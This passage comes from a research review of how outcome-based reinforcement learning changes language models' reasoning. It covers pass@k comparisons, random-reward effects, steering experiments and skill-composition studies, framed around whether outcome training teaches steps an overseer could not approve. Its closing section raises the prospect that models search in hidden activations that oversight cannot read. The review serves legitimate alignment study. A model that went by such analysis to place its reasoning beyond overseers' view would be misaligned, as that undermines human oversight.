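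Among models whose base models had the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models overall improved by 13.3 points a year, so progress at fixed perplexity was 52% as fast (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The results were similar whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code, web pages or other text. This partly addresses the worry about OpenAI's record that newer models may look better on code only because they trained on more of it.

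Ivanov's 52% is the best available estimate of how much recent progress came from outside pretraining, but it doesn't isolate the share due to outcome training. It uses release date as a proxy for everything else that improved over those 18 months, including other kinds of fine-tuning and longer chains of thought. It also leaves out the initial gain from turning base models into reasoning models, because every model in the sample was a reasoning model. Ivanov was unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models.

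### Why the gain has no clean split

Dividing a gain between two causes is simple only if each adds the same amount regardless of the other. Under the reweighting formula, this condition can fail badly. Suppose we apply ideal outcome training, with β at 0.2 as before, to a weaker base model that solves a problem 0.1% of the time and a stronger one that solves it 5% of the time.

| Success rate | Before outcome training | After outcome training |
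|---|---|---|
| Weaker base model | 0.1% | 12.9% |
| Stronger base model | 5% | 88.7% |

The stronger model with outcome training scores 88.6 percentage points higher than the weaker model without it. Outcome training's share of that gain depends on which change is counted first, and neither order is more correct. Outcome training adds 12.8 points (14% of the total) if it is counted before the switch to the better base model, and 83.7 points (94%) if it is counted after.

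The split of credit also depends on the scale used to measure the gains. On a log-odds scale, outcome training always adds 5 in this example and the better base model always adds about 4, so outcome training would get 56% of the credit in either order. But benchmarks report percentages, and real training does not follow the formula. With groups of 16, more than 98% of the weaker model's groups would contain no correct answer, and it might learn almost nothing. Whether outcome training works at all can therefore depend on better pretraining. Thinking time makes the credit even harder to divide, because models without outcome training use it poorly. Epoch AI found the same difficulty in its data, since developers adopted more reinforcement learning, more computation per answer and written reasoning within the same few months.

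Outcome training on one model can also improve others. Once a program has confirmed an answer, the reasoning behind it can be used to train other models, including ones with no reasoning stage of their own. Epoch AI suspects that this is why one version of xAI's Grok 3 is strong at mathematics. If a developer includes such text in pretraining, the base model will be better partly because of earlier outcome training. Microsoft excluded text written by language models, so MAI-Thinking-1's base model could not have picked up much of this reasoning secondhand. That makes the effect of its own outcome training easier to isolate than in most models.

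Even a precise figure for the gain from outcome training would not show how much capability came from search over outcomes in the sense that matters to Christiano and Yudkowsky. In the earlier ten-step example, making each familiar step 95% reliable instead of 80% raised the success rate from 11% to 60%. Outcome training could produce that gain without teaching the model any step that an overseer would reject. It could also teach the model a decisive move that no overseer would have thought to approve, yet raise its benchmark score by only a few points.

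## Does training on outcomes add abilities that the base model lacked?

Yue and colleagues found that base models overtake their outcome-trained versions when both get enough attempts. Researchers have argued since 2025 about whether this means the training adds no new abilities.

### Where the curves cross

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues compared four base models with versions that other researchers had trained using GRPO. The base models were Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They also tested models trained for programming and for questions about images, which started from models that already had some fine-tuning. Both models in a pair got the same prompt, without worked examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens per answer. The largest k was typically 128, 256 or 1,024.

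The trained models led with one attempt per problem (k = 1), but the base models improved faster with more attempts and overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science questions, the largest base model was about nine points ahead at k = 128.

The trained models also solved very few problems that their base models missed. On AIME 2024, one base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Among about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, only one of which the starting model had missed. Yue and colleagues also found that, on two AIME problems, the base model predicted the trained model's answers about as well as it predicted the most predictable of its own.

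Distillation gave a different result. DeepSeek had trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on solutions written by R1, and the resulting model beat its base model at every k. The distilled model gained abilities that its base model lacked, but this does not cleanly separate distillation from outcome training, because outcome training on a much larger base model had helped to produce those abilities in R1.

Yue and colleagues concluded that outcome training makes a model more likely to find solutions its base model could already find, but adds no fundamentally new reasoning and often narrows the range of problems the model can solve. They limited this conclusion to current methods. Much longer training, better exploration or tasks with many rounds of interaction might change the result.

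Their own controlled experiment on Qwen2.5-7B supports the first part of the conclusion better than the claim about narrowing.

| Training | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

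Omni-MATH is a set of olympiad-style problems, and MATH-500 is a 500-problem sample of the MATH benchmark. After 150 training steps, the trained model and the base model were practically tied at k = 256. Five other training algorithms gave similar results, and on MATH-500 all six trained models matched or slightly beat the base model. Clear narrowing appeared only with further training.

### Counting the problems gained and lost

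A model's average score can stay the same while the set of questions it solves changes, so Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, compared models question by question, with up to 16,384 attempts on some tasks. They counted a question as gained if only the trained model ever solved it, and as lost if only the starting model did. Losses outnumbered gains in all eight comparisons.

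Some of this turnover is due to chance. A model that solves a problem on average once in 4,096 attempts will fail it in a run of 4,096 attempts 37% of the time, so two runs of the same model would also show gains and losses. But chance alone would produce about equal numbers of each. One 14-billion-parameter model gained 16 questions and lost 23, which could easily be noise, but a smaller model gained 48 and lost 175, a difference too large to be noise.

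Wu and colleagues also trained one base model in two ways on the same mathematics dataset, once with rewards and once by imitating written solutions. On Minerva, the reward-trained model scored 40.8% with a single attempt, against 36.0% for the imitation-trained model. With 256 attempts it scored 55.2%, below both the imitation-trained model (66.9%) and the original base model (63.2%). Imitation gave broader coverage with the same model and problems, so the losses came from something about this kind of reward training.

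### Getting the gain without training

If outcome training only makes likely answers likelier, it should be possible to get the same effect by sampling differently. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this. Let p(x) be the base model's probability of writing a whole answer x. They sample each answer with probability proportional to

p(x)^α

and found that α = 4 worked best. An answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. Unlike outcome training, this method uses no reward and never checks an answer.

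Sharpening whole answers differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens the choice of each token separately. Suppose that a model can write only three answers: AB with probability 0.4, and BA and BB with probability 0.3 each. B is the more likely first token, at 0.6. Sharpening each token with a power of 4 makes the model start with B 84% of the time, but sharpening whole answers with the same power makes it write AB 61% of the time, because AB is the most likely complete answer. The method therefore favors a first step that leads to one very likely continuation over a step that leads to several less likely ones.

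Nobody can compute p(x)^α for every possible answer, so Karan and Du use a standard technique for approximate sampling called Metropolis–Hastings:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens.
2. The program picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The program compares the old and new versions by p(x)^α, corrected for how likely the model was to propose each. It always accepts a version that scores at least as well, and accepts a worse one with a probability equal to the ratio of the scores.
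4. After ten rewrites, the model adds the next block.

This sampling method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 from 49.6% with ordinary sampling to 74.8%, compared with 78.5% after GRPO. On a set of short programming tasks, the method scored 57.3% and the GRPO model, which had trained only on mathematics, scored 53.7%. The method uses about nine times as many tokens per answer as ordinary sampling. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a later method that reaches similar accuracy 7 to 40 times faster.

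This is weaker evidence that the ability was already there than it looks, because the comparison exaggerates the method's advantage. Lowering the temperature alone brought the base model to 69.0%, so much of the gap came from sampling the base model too randomly. Some of the GRPO runs were also weak. Training Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini barely changed its mathematics score and lowered its programming score from 21.3% to 13.4%.

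Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, ran a harder test with a lower starting temperature and more effective reward training. On MATH-500, the sampling method recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain from training across three pairs of models. On AIME problems, it brought no consistent gain, and more answers ended in repetition or without a result. Sharpening explains part of the improvement on moderately difficult problems but very little on hard ones.

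### A base model with some guidance

Other experiments used the trained model to steer the base model as it wrote. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) used patterns in a trained model's internal activity to sort the sentences in its reasoning into 5 to 15 kinds, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each kind, they found a direction in the base model's activity that makes it write that kind of sentence. The base model then wrote the answers. Whenever the two models disagreed about the next token, the researchers used the trained model's activity to choose a kind of sentence and pushed the base model's activity in the corresponding direction.

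For four models trained by rewards alone, steering the base model on only about 5% to 12% of tokens recovered an average of 76% of the gap between the base and trained models. For four distilled models, steering recovered 11%. In controls on two of the reward-trained pairs, choosing the kind of reasoning at random cut the recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%, and steering in random directions made the base model worse. Venhoff and colleagues concluded that reward training mostly teaches a model when to use kinds of reasoning it already has, while distillation also teaches new ones.

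Steering worked less well than average for larger models and harder questions. At 32 billion parameters, it recovered 94% of the gap on grade-school problems but only about 50% to 60% on competition problems. The low figure for distilled models could also mean the method failed to find the right directions.

Zhang and colleagues used a simpler procedure. The base model writes the answer, but wherever its top-ranked next token differs from the trained model's, the program inserts the trained model's token. Replacing about 4% of tokens this way raised accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 18.4%, compared with 19.3% for the trained model, and recovered 90.5% of the gain from training.

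Making the base model start with "Alright", as the trained model always did, recovered 35% of the gain. Later insertions recovered more of it, and simple rules could not replace them. Forcing the base model to write "Wait" at set places lowered its accuracy to 4.5%, even though the trained model often uses that word. About three-quarters of the insertions in successful answers to hard problems were ordinary changes of wording.

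The trained model chose 4% of the tokens, or around 250 in an average answer of about 6,200. The base model could carry on from nearly all of these choices, but it could not have made them unaided. When the program used the base model's own first choice at the same positions, most of the benefit from the later insertions disappeared. In these experiments, the gain came from decisions about what to do next. Venhoff and colleagues' title is therefore about right, but learning when to do something may be most of the difficulty in a hard problem.

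### Gains from random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that training a model on random rewards can improve its accuracy, even though such rewards should not teach it which steps lead to correct answers. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewards for correct answers.

*Spurious Rewards* attributes Qwen's gains in mathematics from random rewards to GRPO's clipping rule, which limits how much a token's probability can change. With a limit of 20%, a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while a token at 90% can rise to 100%. Random rewards push probabilities up and down equally, so this asymmetry can favor whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen often reasons in the style of computer code, which helps with mathematics.

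*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers another explanation, that Qwen had already seen the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which reviews the dispute, reports that when given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this explanation because the datasets are missing from Qwen's listed training sources. That is weaker evidence than the completion test, since the list may be incomplete. The paper also finds that random rewards with clipping mainly change how spread out the model's choices are.

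The starting model and the prompt matter too. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that training with random rewards on strings of random tokens had very different effects depending on whether the strings came with a mathematics instruction. This suggests that such training brings out behavior the model already associates with the instruction.

Llama and another open model, OLMo 2, gained little or got worse with random rewards, and Qwen's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025. The finding therefore shows that one popular pairing of model and benchmark, Qwen and MATH-500, can be misleading. It does not show that rewards carry no information in general. Studies that rely on this pairing now need a control with random rewards.

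### Counting only sound reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that base models catch up partly by guessing. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. They therefore count a success only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct, a measure they call CoT-Pass@K.

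One study compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with a variant of GRPO. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as the number of attempts grew, as usual. A stricter measure also required the chain of thought to be correct, which a smaller reasoning model judged several times for each attempt. On this measure, the trained model kept a clear lead on AIME 2024 and 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The lead on AIME 2025 is the better evidence because the problems appeared after the base model's training data ended. The difference was small on easier benchmarks, and training brought no improvement on Minerva.

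Rewarding correct answers can also favor sound reasoning. Suppose that 20% of a model's reasoning chains are sound, and that sound chains reach the right answer 90% of the time while flawed ones do so 10% of the time. The average reward is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, with a standard deviation of 0.44. In a large group, GRPO gives a sound chain an average advantage of (0.9 − 0.26)/0.44 = 1.46 and a flawed one (0.1 − 0.26)/0.44 = −0.36, so training makes sound reasoning more common.

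The argument works only if sound chains already exist, so it doesn't show that training creates them. Under the reweighting formula, lucky answers would also remain 31% of the correct answers in this example. When Wen and colleagues repeated the training, many correct answers to easy questions still contained flaws. But the share with sound reasoning rose steadily, which suggests the model was learning habits that carried over between questions.

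The main weakness is the judge, itself a distilled reasoning model, which may give higher marks to the long, explicit style that outcome training produces and lower marks to a base model that skips steps. Wen and colleagues checked some of its hardest verdicts by hand and found it fairly reliable. Yue and colleagues read rare successes on AIME 2024 themselves and found sound reasoning on five of the six problems they could judge for the base model, and on four of six for the trained model. That sample is tiny and comes from a smaller model, but it doesn't suggest that base models' rare successes are mostly luck.

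### Training for longer, or starting earlier

ProRL (2025), short for prolonged reinforcement learning, was a different kind of reply. According to Wen and colleagues, its developers suspected that earlier experiments had covered a single domain and stopped before the model had really begun to explore. ProRL therefore runs GRPO for much longer. It also discards questions that give no useful signal and, as DeepSeek did, periodically replaces the reference model. Several of its developers later wrote *The Invisible Leash?* with Wu.

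The 48 gained and 175 lost questions come from the second version of the ProRL model, and 39 of the gains were outside mathematics. On three kinds of puzzle, including coloring a network with 20 points, the first version still led the starting model at the largest number of attempts tested. These are the best cases in Wu and colleagues' data for an ability that the starting model lacked in practice. The starting model was a small distilled version of R1, so it had already learned from another model's outcome training.

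The same data include large gains that disappear from pass@k when k is large. On another set of hard network-coloring puzzles, training raised accuracy with one attempt from 12% to 96%, but both models reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. There were also real losses on puzzles about counting legs, where the trained model led 28% to 4% with one attempt but trailed 40% to 30% with 1,024. The starting model's 93.3% to 83.3% lead on AIME 2024 after 8,192 attempts is weaker evidence, because even if only a tenth of its attempts were random guesses, they would include the right answer to a given problem 56% of the time.

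In standard training, a model learns nothing from problems it never solves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) therefore proposes training the model on easier problems first to prepare it for harder ones. Wang and colleagues' single-step training on algebra puzzles works on a similar principle.

Starting reward training earlier also changes the result. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematics, and tried reward training (GRPO) on versions saved along the way. After 4 billion tokens, reward training could raise accuracy on grade-school problems from about 2% to 18%. From about 10 billion tokens on, reward training alone matched the usual sequence of imitating solutions first and then training on rewards.

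Training directly on rewards raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When the model had first been trained to imitate written solutions to the same questions, reward training raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. Some of the narrowing in other studies may therefore depend on what a model has learned before reward training starts. But 32 attempts are too few to test the crossings that Yue and colleagues found at larger k. The earliest successes, between 4 and 10 billion tokens, were also inconsistent. Some runs improved a lot and others not at all, and the published scores for those versions are the best of four runs. On harder competition problems, reward training added 5 to 10 points but never matched imitation.

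### What a crossing proves

Suppose a base model solves each problem in one half of a test 30% of the time and each problem in the other half 1% of the time. Training raises the first rate to 95% and lowers the second to 0.5%. Pass@1 rises from 15.5% to 47.8%, while pass@256 falls from 96% to 86%. The pass@k curves cross even though the trained model can still solve every problem. A crossing therefore shows that some successes have become rarer, but it can't show that the model has lost an ability altogether.

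A base model's eventual success on a problem does not show that training added nothing, because a model with any nonzero chance of solving a problem will eventually solve it given unlimited attempts. Wu and colleagues therefore call a problem accessible only if the model's chance of solving it exceeds a chosen threshold. If a base model solves a problem once in a million attempts and training raises this to one in two, the base model had the ability only in a very weak sense, and the practical gain is large.

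However, most of the measured gains were much smaller than that. When a base model matches its trained version at k = 256, each sample usually has at least a one in several hundred chance of being correct on the problems the base model solves. A qualified version of Yue and colleagues' main finding therefore still holds, which is that outcome training has mostly turned occasional successes into frequent ones on short mathematics and programming problems. Their stronger claim, that the base model sets a limit on what training can reach, doesn't follow from any finite number of samples.

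Whether training appears to add an ability depends heavily on the length of the task. In the earlier ten-step example, training raised the reliability of each step from 80% to 95%, and the base model could catch up within a few dozen attempts. On a task with 50 such steps, the same training would raise the success rate per attempt from about 1 in 70,000 to 1 in 13. Pass@1024 would therefore show a new ability on the 50-step task but not on the ten-step one, although the model had learned the same thing.

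The analysis of predictability holds only in part. Even if each token had a probability of about 0.83, a typical 1,000-token answer would have a total probability of around 10⁻⁷⁹, so no particular long answer is "in" the base model in any useful sense. A high average token probability can also hide a few unlikely choices that decide the outcome. Zhang and colleagues' insertions suggest that such choices matter.

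Some trained models do lose variety, but the loss may be avoidable. With 256 attempts on the AIME problems, Zhang and colleagues' base and trained models each solved about 61%, while the base model with insertions solved 67.5%. That lead was statistically significant over the trained model but not over the base model.

All these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and nearly all the problems required a single written answer. The results provide little evidence about the largest models or about agents that act over many steps.

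The encouraging part for Christiano is that a base model could already write most of the steps, so a human overseer could probably have judged them. The overseer would still have had to say which step to take next. On the hardest problems in these experiments, the base model's own preferences were little help with that choice, and the trained model had learned from outcomes which step to take.

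## Does training on outcomes teach models to combine skills?

Base models have read so much text that nobody knows exactly which steps of an ordinary benchmark problem they have already learned. Several research groups have therefore built artificial tasks where they teach a model each step themselves, reward it only for correct final answers, and then test whether it can combine the steps.

### Why chaining steps can produce new answers

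Writing out a chain of thought can help a model answer a question, even though it adds no information about the world. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, attribute this benefit to training data that comes in overlapping clusters. For example, an encyclopedia's page on France names Paris as the capital, and its page on Paris describes the climate, but the page on France probably doesn't mention the capital's climate. A model asked about the climate of France's capital can first write "Paris" and then use two facts it has learned well, instead of a connection it has rarely seen.

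More generally, suppose that A affects C only through B, and that the training data shows A with B and B with C, but never A with C. The model can still work out the missing relationship by adding up over the possible values of B:

P(C|A) = Σ P(C|B) P(B|A)

Prystawski and colleagues proved that, for an idealized model trained only on neighboring pairs, this route is less biased than a direct answer. The training objective pulls every prediction partly toward a uniform guess, so predictions for pairs that appear in the data mix the truth with that guess. A and C never appear together in the data, so the direct answer is just the uniform guess.

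Suppose A, B and C are yes-or-no variables, B matches A 90% of the time, and C matches B 90% of the time. C then matches A 82% of the time. The direct guess is 50%, which is off by 32 points. If the model's estimate for each link is a weighted average of the true rate (80% weight) and a 50% guess (20% weight), it estimates each link at 82% instead of 90%. Chaining those two estimates gives 70% for how often C matches A, which is off by about 12 points.

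They also trained transformers on artificial networks of 100 variables. Intermediate steps improved the estimates only when each training sample covered a cluster of closely related variables. The models did about as well when they chose their own intermediate variables as when the researchers supplied the ideal ones.

The models learned both the links and the habit of moving from one to the next by predicting text, without rewards. However, a model can learn the links without learning this habit.

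### Rewarding combinations of known functions

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught Llama 3.1 8B a set of 25 functions that transform a string of letters, for example by removing repeats. The functions had names such as func_16, which gave no clue to what they did. The researchers then trained the model on nested problems such as func_16(func_15(x)), rewarding only the correct final string. The test problems used functions that had not appeared in this second stage.

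Rewarding the model for solving single functions raised its accuracy on them to about 90%, but its accuracy stayed below 25% on pairs of nested functions and near zero on three or more. If its success rates on single functions had multiplied, it would have solved 81% of pairs and 73% of triples. Rewarding it for solving pairs raised its accuracy on triples from 5% to about 30% and on four nested functions from 1% to 15%.

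This fits the search account's prediction better than the combining account's, because success stayed low until the models were rewarded for combinations. It stayed low because, without rewards for pairs, the models ignored the nesting altogether in more than half of their answers to three-function problems. After rewards for pairs, none of their answers ignored it, and the most common mistake was getting a single function wrong.

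The trained model's lead over the starting model also grew with more attempts, unlike on the standard benchmarks where base models catch up. On problems with five nested functions, the lead rose from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024.

Some of what the model learned from string problems transferred to Countdown, a puzzle in which a player combines given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. Training with rewards on the string problems raised accuracy on three-number Countdown puzzles from about 17% to 35%, although the model had never received a reward for Countdown. The same training did not improve Countdown accuracy in a model that lacked basic Countdown skills.

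Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, studied this dependence on earlier skills more directly. They wrote fictional biographies, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on some of the facts, and supplied others in the prompt. One question asks what the business partner of a publication's new chief editor does for a living. The prompt names the editor, but the model has to remember from training who the partner is.

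A model that imitated worked answers to such combined questions scored 90% on familiar question patterns but 18% when a question involved a relation it had never practiced. A model that had practiced recall and reading separately scored 35% and 24% on the same tests before outcome training. But it gained far more from that training, and it ended with a higher score on the unpracticed relations however the researchers divided the data between imitation and rewards. Only models that had learned both skills beforehand generalized well.

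### Practicing skills one at a time

A model therefore needs to know the individual skills to combine them, but practicing them separately may not be enough. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) started with a model trained to imitate worked solutions to chains of three string functions. They then trained it on outcomes for 300 steps, using either single functions or chains of three. Accuracy on unseen chains of four rose from 4.8% to 14.8% after training on single functions and to 42.6% after training on chains of three.

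Kong and colleagues also left eight functions out of the outcome training and then tried to add them back. Practicing the missing functions alone did not restore performance on longer chains, but practicing chains that contained them largely did. They point out that a model has to learn where to send each intermediate result as well as how to carry out each operation. Worked examples tend to show an operation in the same few settings, so a model can copy them without learning to separate these two skills.

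*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the same asymmetry in models rewarded for operations on data structures, such as inserting an item into a list. Training on single operations did not reliably help with sequences of them, but training on sequences mostly preserved or improved performance on single operations. The gap was widest on tasks that combined several branches of a computation. Models trained only on the single operations performed those almost perfectly, but their scores on the full task quickly fell to near zero as problems grew. *OMEGA* (2025) reports a similar result in mathematics. After outcome training on two skills, models often scored above 69% on each, but almost always failed to generalize to problems that needed both.

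He and colleagues attribute the asymmetry partly to compounding errors and partly to what the model is trained on. A sequence requires the model to work from the results of its own earlier operations, and exercises with a single operation may not cover this.

Wang and colleagues' algebra puzzles are an exception, because rewarding single operations did improve success on multi-step problems. Their models may already have been able to chain the operations, in which case the main obstacle was unreliable steps. Yuan and colleagues' model mostly ignored how the functions were nested, and executing each function better could not fix that.

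### When the model has never seen a combination

*Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (Ni, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports a much more negative result. The researchers trained 45-million-parameter transformers from scratch on two operations. One replaced each character in a string according to a fixed map, and the other moved the first character to the end. During pretraining, the models saw each operation applied twice in a row, but never one followed by the other. They scored 0% on sequences that mixed the two operations, both before and after outcome training.

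This changed when mixed sequences made up 2.5% of the pretraining data. The models then got 75% of them exactly right, and outcome training raised that by up to 10 percentage points, so most of the ability came from the examples rather than the rewards.

*Select and Improve* (2026) describes a similar threshold in a different kind of arithmetic. When rewarded on problems with three to five parts, models that had seen worked examples of two-part problems improved substantially, while models that had learned only the separate skills did not improve at all. The paper notes the tension with Yuan and colleagues' results.

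| Study | What the model knew first | What the rewards covered | Result on combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Single functions | Single functions | Near zero on triples |
| Yuan and colleagues | Single functions | Pairs | About 30% on triples |
| Kong and colleagues | Chains of three | Single functions | 14.8% on chains of four |
| Kong and colleagues | Chains of three | Chains of three | 42.6% on chains of four |
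| Ni and colleagues | Each operation repeated | Mixed pairs | 0% on mixed pairs |
| *Select and Improve* | Separate skills | Three to five parts | No improvement |

Whether the model ever received a first reward probably explains most of the disagreement, since GRPO teaches the model nothing without one. Ni and colleagues used only 1,000 examples in this stage, so a very rare success was unlikely to appear. Llama's training data probably included plenty of code with nested functions, and Llama could already solve many of the pairs given enough attempts. Yuan and colleagues also began with pairs, the easiest combinations, whereas the models in *Select and Improve* had to start with at least three parts.

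Cheng and colleagues' advice to teach skills separately seems to conflict with Kong and colleagues' finding that training went better when the model first imitated combined examples. Both results are consistent with the idea that outcome training helps when a model knows the individual skills and can still gain from trying new combinations. In Cheng and colleagues' study, the model already scored 90% on familiar patterns after training on combined examples, so it had little left to learn from rewards on the same kinds of question. Kong and colleagues found that outcome training worked best when it used combinations that the imitation stage had not covered, and worst when that stage had covered them all.

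### What the rewards select

*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) trained a small transformer on random chains of rewriting rules, such as ae → c and bc → a. The researchers then gave the model longer strings to reduce to a single symbol, and rewarded it for the correct format and final symbol, whether or not the steps in between followed the rules. A program could check every step the model wrote.

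The model could write only 256 tokens, and harder problems needed more steps than would fit, so it had to find shortcuts. A valid shortcut combines several rules into one step. For example, the rules turn bae into bc and then bc into a, so the model can go straight from bae to a. An invalid shortcut makes a change that the rules don't allow.

With 1,024 attempts, the starting model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups. After outcome training, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts. During training, it first became better at single rewrites, then started merging them. By the end, most of its merged sequences were ones it had used earlier.

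Abdulsalam and colleagues compared this with rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate only its own successful answers. That method improved faster at first but leveled off and produced many more invalid shortcuts. GRPO also trains on the failures, which helps to filter out such shortcuts. In the earlier group of eight answers, each of the two correct ones had an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Suppose an invalid shortcut appears in one correct answer and five wrong ones. The total push on it is 1.73 − 5 × 0.58, or about −1.2, so GRPO makes it rarer. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to copy the whole correct answer, including the shortcut. Yuan and colleagues found a similar gap on string problems, where rejection fine-tuning scored 15% on pairs and outcome training scored 64%.

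The order of steps in the pretraining data mattered as well. One model had seen about as many reductions as another but had seen several in a row less often, and it did not develop shortcuts the way the other did. Outcome training needed short chains of reductions to build on, as well as the individual rules.

The results also held for Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained model, on a task of simplifying logic circuits. Before outcome training, it rarely solved circuits that required shortcuts, even with 1,024 attempts. Afterwards, with 16 attempts, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 circuits in four increasingly difficult groups of 40, using at least one valid shortcut in every solution. One shortcut replaced X ∨ (Y ⊕ Y) with X, because Y ⊕ Y means "exactly one of Y and Y is true", which is always false. No training problem had required this shortcut, yet the model applied it correctly in seven of nine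 test circuits.

In these experiments, the outcome reward selects a way of combining learned steps. The search account describes how the model came to prefer that strategy, and the combining account describes what the strategy consists of, so evidence for one is not automatically evidence against the other.

This is partly encouraging for Christiano. A person could quickly check the circuit shortcut, and could check any valid shortcut in the grammar by writing out the steps it replaces. But an overseer would still have to know which combinations are worth learning. That information came from final answers here, and from the hand-written rule in the card-shuffling experiment.

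None of these studies rewarded a model for steps that an overseer approved, so they don't show whether good oversight could have taught the same combinations of skills. One comparison by He and colleagues comes close to testing this. A model trained to imitate correct step-by-step solutions written by a program did well on problems of the sizes it had practiced but much worse on larger ones. Outcome training carried over better to the larger problems. That counts against a single round of imitation, but iterated amplification would collect new solutions from a stronger system as the problems grew.

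### Which combinations remain hard

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used Countdown to study the kinds of skill combination that models learn. They trained models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters by rewarding them for solving puzzles with three or four numbers. Given 32 attempts at each puzzle, the trained models solved 68% to 75% of five-number puzzles and 41% to 45% of six-number puzzles.

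They also removed every puzzle whose solution was built around A/B + C. The 1.5-billion-parameter model still learned to use these patterns. The base model could also write such expressions, but it very rarely did so for a puzzle that called for them, even with 512 times the training budget. As in the experiments that inserted tokens into a base model's answers, much of what training added was the ability to choose when to use something the base model could already produce.

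An expression's shape affected how reliably the models used it. In A/(B − C/D), the model must write the first division before working out the three-number part that follows. Park and colleagues call this a "lookahead bottleneck". When the smallest model used expressions whose main operation was division, it was right 88% of the time if each side had two numbers, 77% if the three-number part came first, and 61% if it came last. A model trained by imitation learned the shapes in a different order, so the difficulty does not seem to come from the puzzles alone.

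The bottleneck may matter less for larger models. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the corresponding figures were 91%, 83% and 80%, and with subtraction it did slightly better when the three-number part came last. A preliminary study of a theorem-proving model found that it also tended to produce proofs with balanced parts rather than proofs with the complex part last. If a plan's benefit comes only much later, a model may rarely complete the plan successfully, leaving outcome training little to reinforce.

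### From toy tasks to larger models

In *Composition-RL*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to ordinary mathematics problems and models with up to 30 billion parameters. They joined two problems by making a number in the second depend on the answer to the first. For example, the first might ask for the sum of the solutions to |2n − 7| = 3, which is 7. The second then contains an unknown Y that is 6 less than that sum.

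With the same number of training problems, chaining raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average on four mathematics tests from 16.6% to 18.8%. Using the full set of about 199,000 chained problems raised it to 20.2%, and moving gradually from single problems to chains of three raised it to 26.3%. The largest model improved from 15.5% to 29.8%, but this probably exaggerates the benefit, because after ordinary outcome training it scored below even the 4-billion-parameter model.

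Chaining makes easy problems harder, so these gains could come partly from the added difficulty rather than from learning to combine skills. In one ordinary run, the model soon answered about 75% of the problems correctly on every attempt, leaving only about 3,000 of 12,000 to learn from. Chaining makes many of the easy problems useful again, but difficult single problems might have helped for the same reason.

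Kong and colleagues looked for signs of recombination in existing models by comparing two versions of Qwen3-4B on 643 mathematics problems. The version with more reasoning training used a wider variety of short sequences of skills. This fits the toy results, but the versions may differ in other ways that affect the comparison.

The toy experiments are good evidence that outcome training can teach a model to combine skills, but weaker evidence about how often it does so in the largest models. Those models were trained on many more combinations, so they should get a first reward more often, except on combinations that hardly anyone has written down. Real skills also have less definite boundaries than string functions, and many real tasks have no exact checker. Finally, the researchers designed the tasks to be solvable with steps the model had already learned, so the experiments can't show how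 often a hard real problem needs a step the model has never learned.

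## Do trained models search within their own reasoning?

The rewards in these experiments selected among chains of steps that a model had written. A trained model might also search internally while it works on a single answer. An overseer could read that search if it happened in the chain of thought, but not if it happened in the activations, the numbers a network computes to produce each word.

### Backtracking and checking in the chain of thought

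In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two base models of similar size, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B, to solve Countdown puzzles. Both started with similarly low scores. After the same 250 steps of outcome training, Qwen scored about 60% and Llama about 30%.

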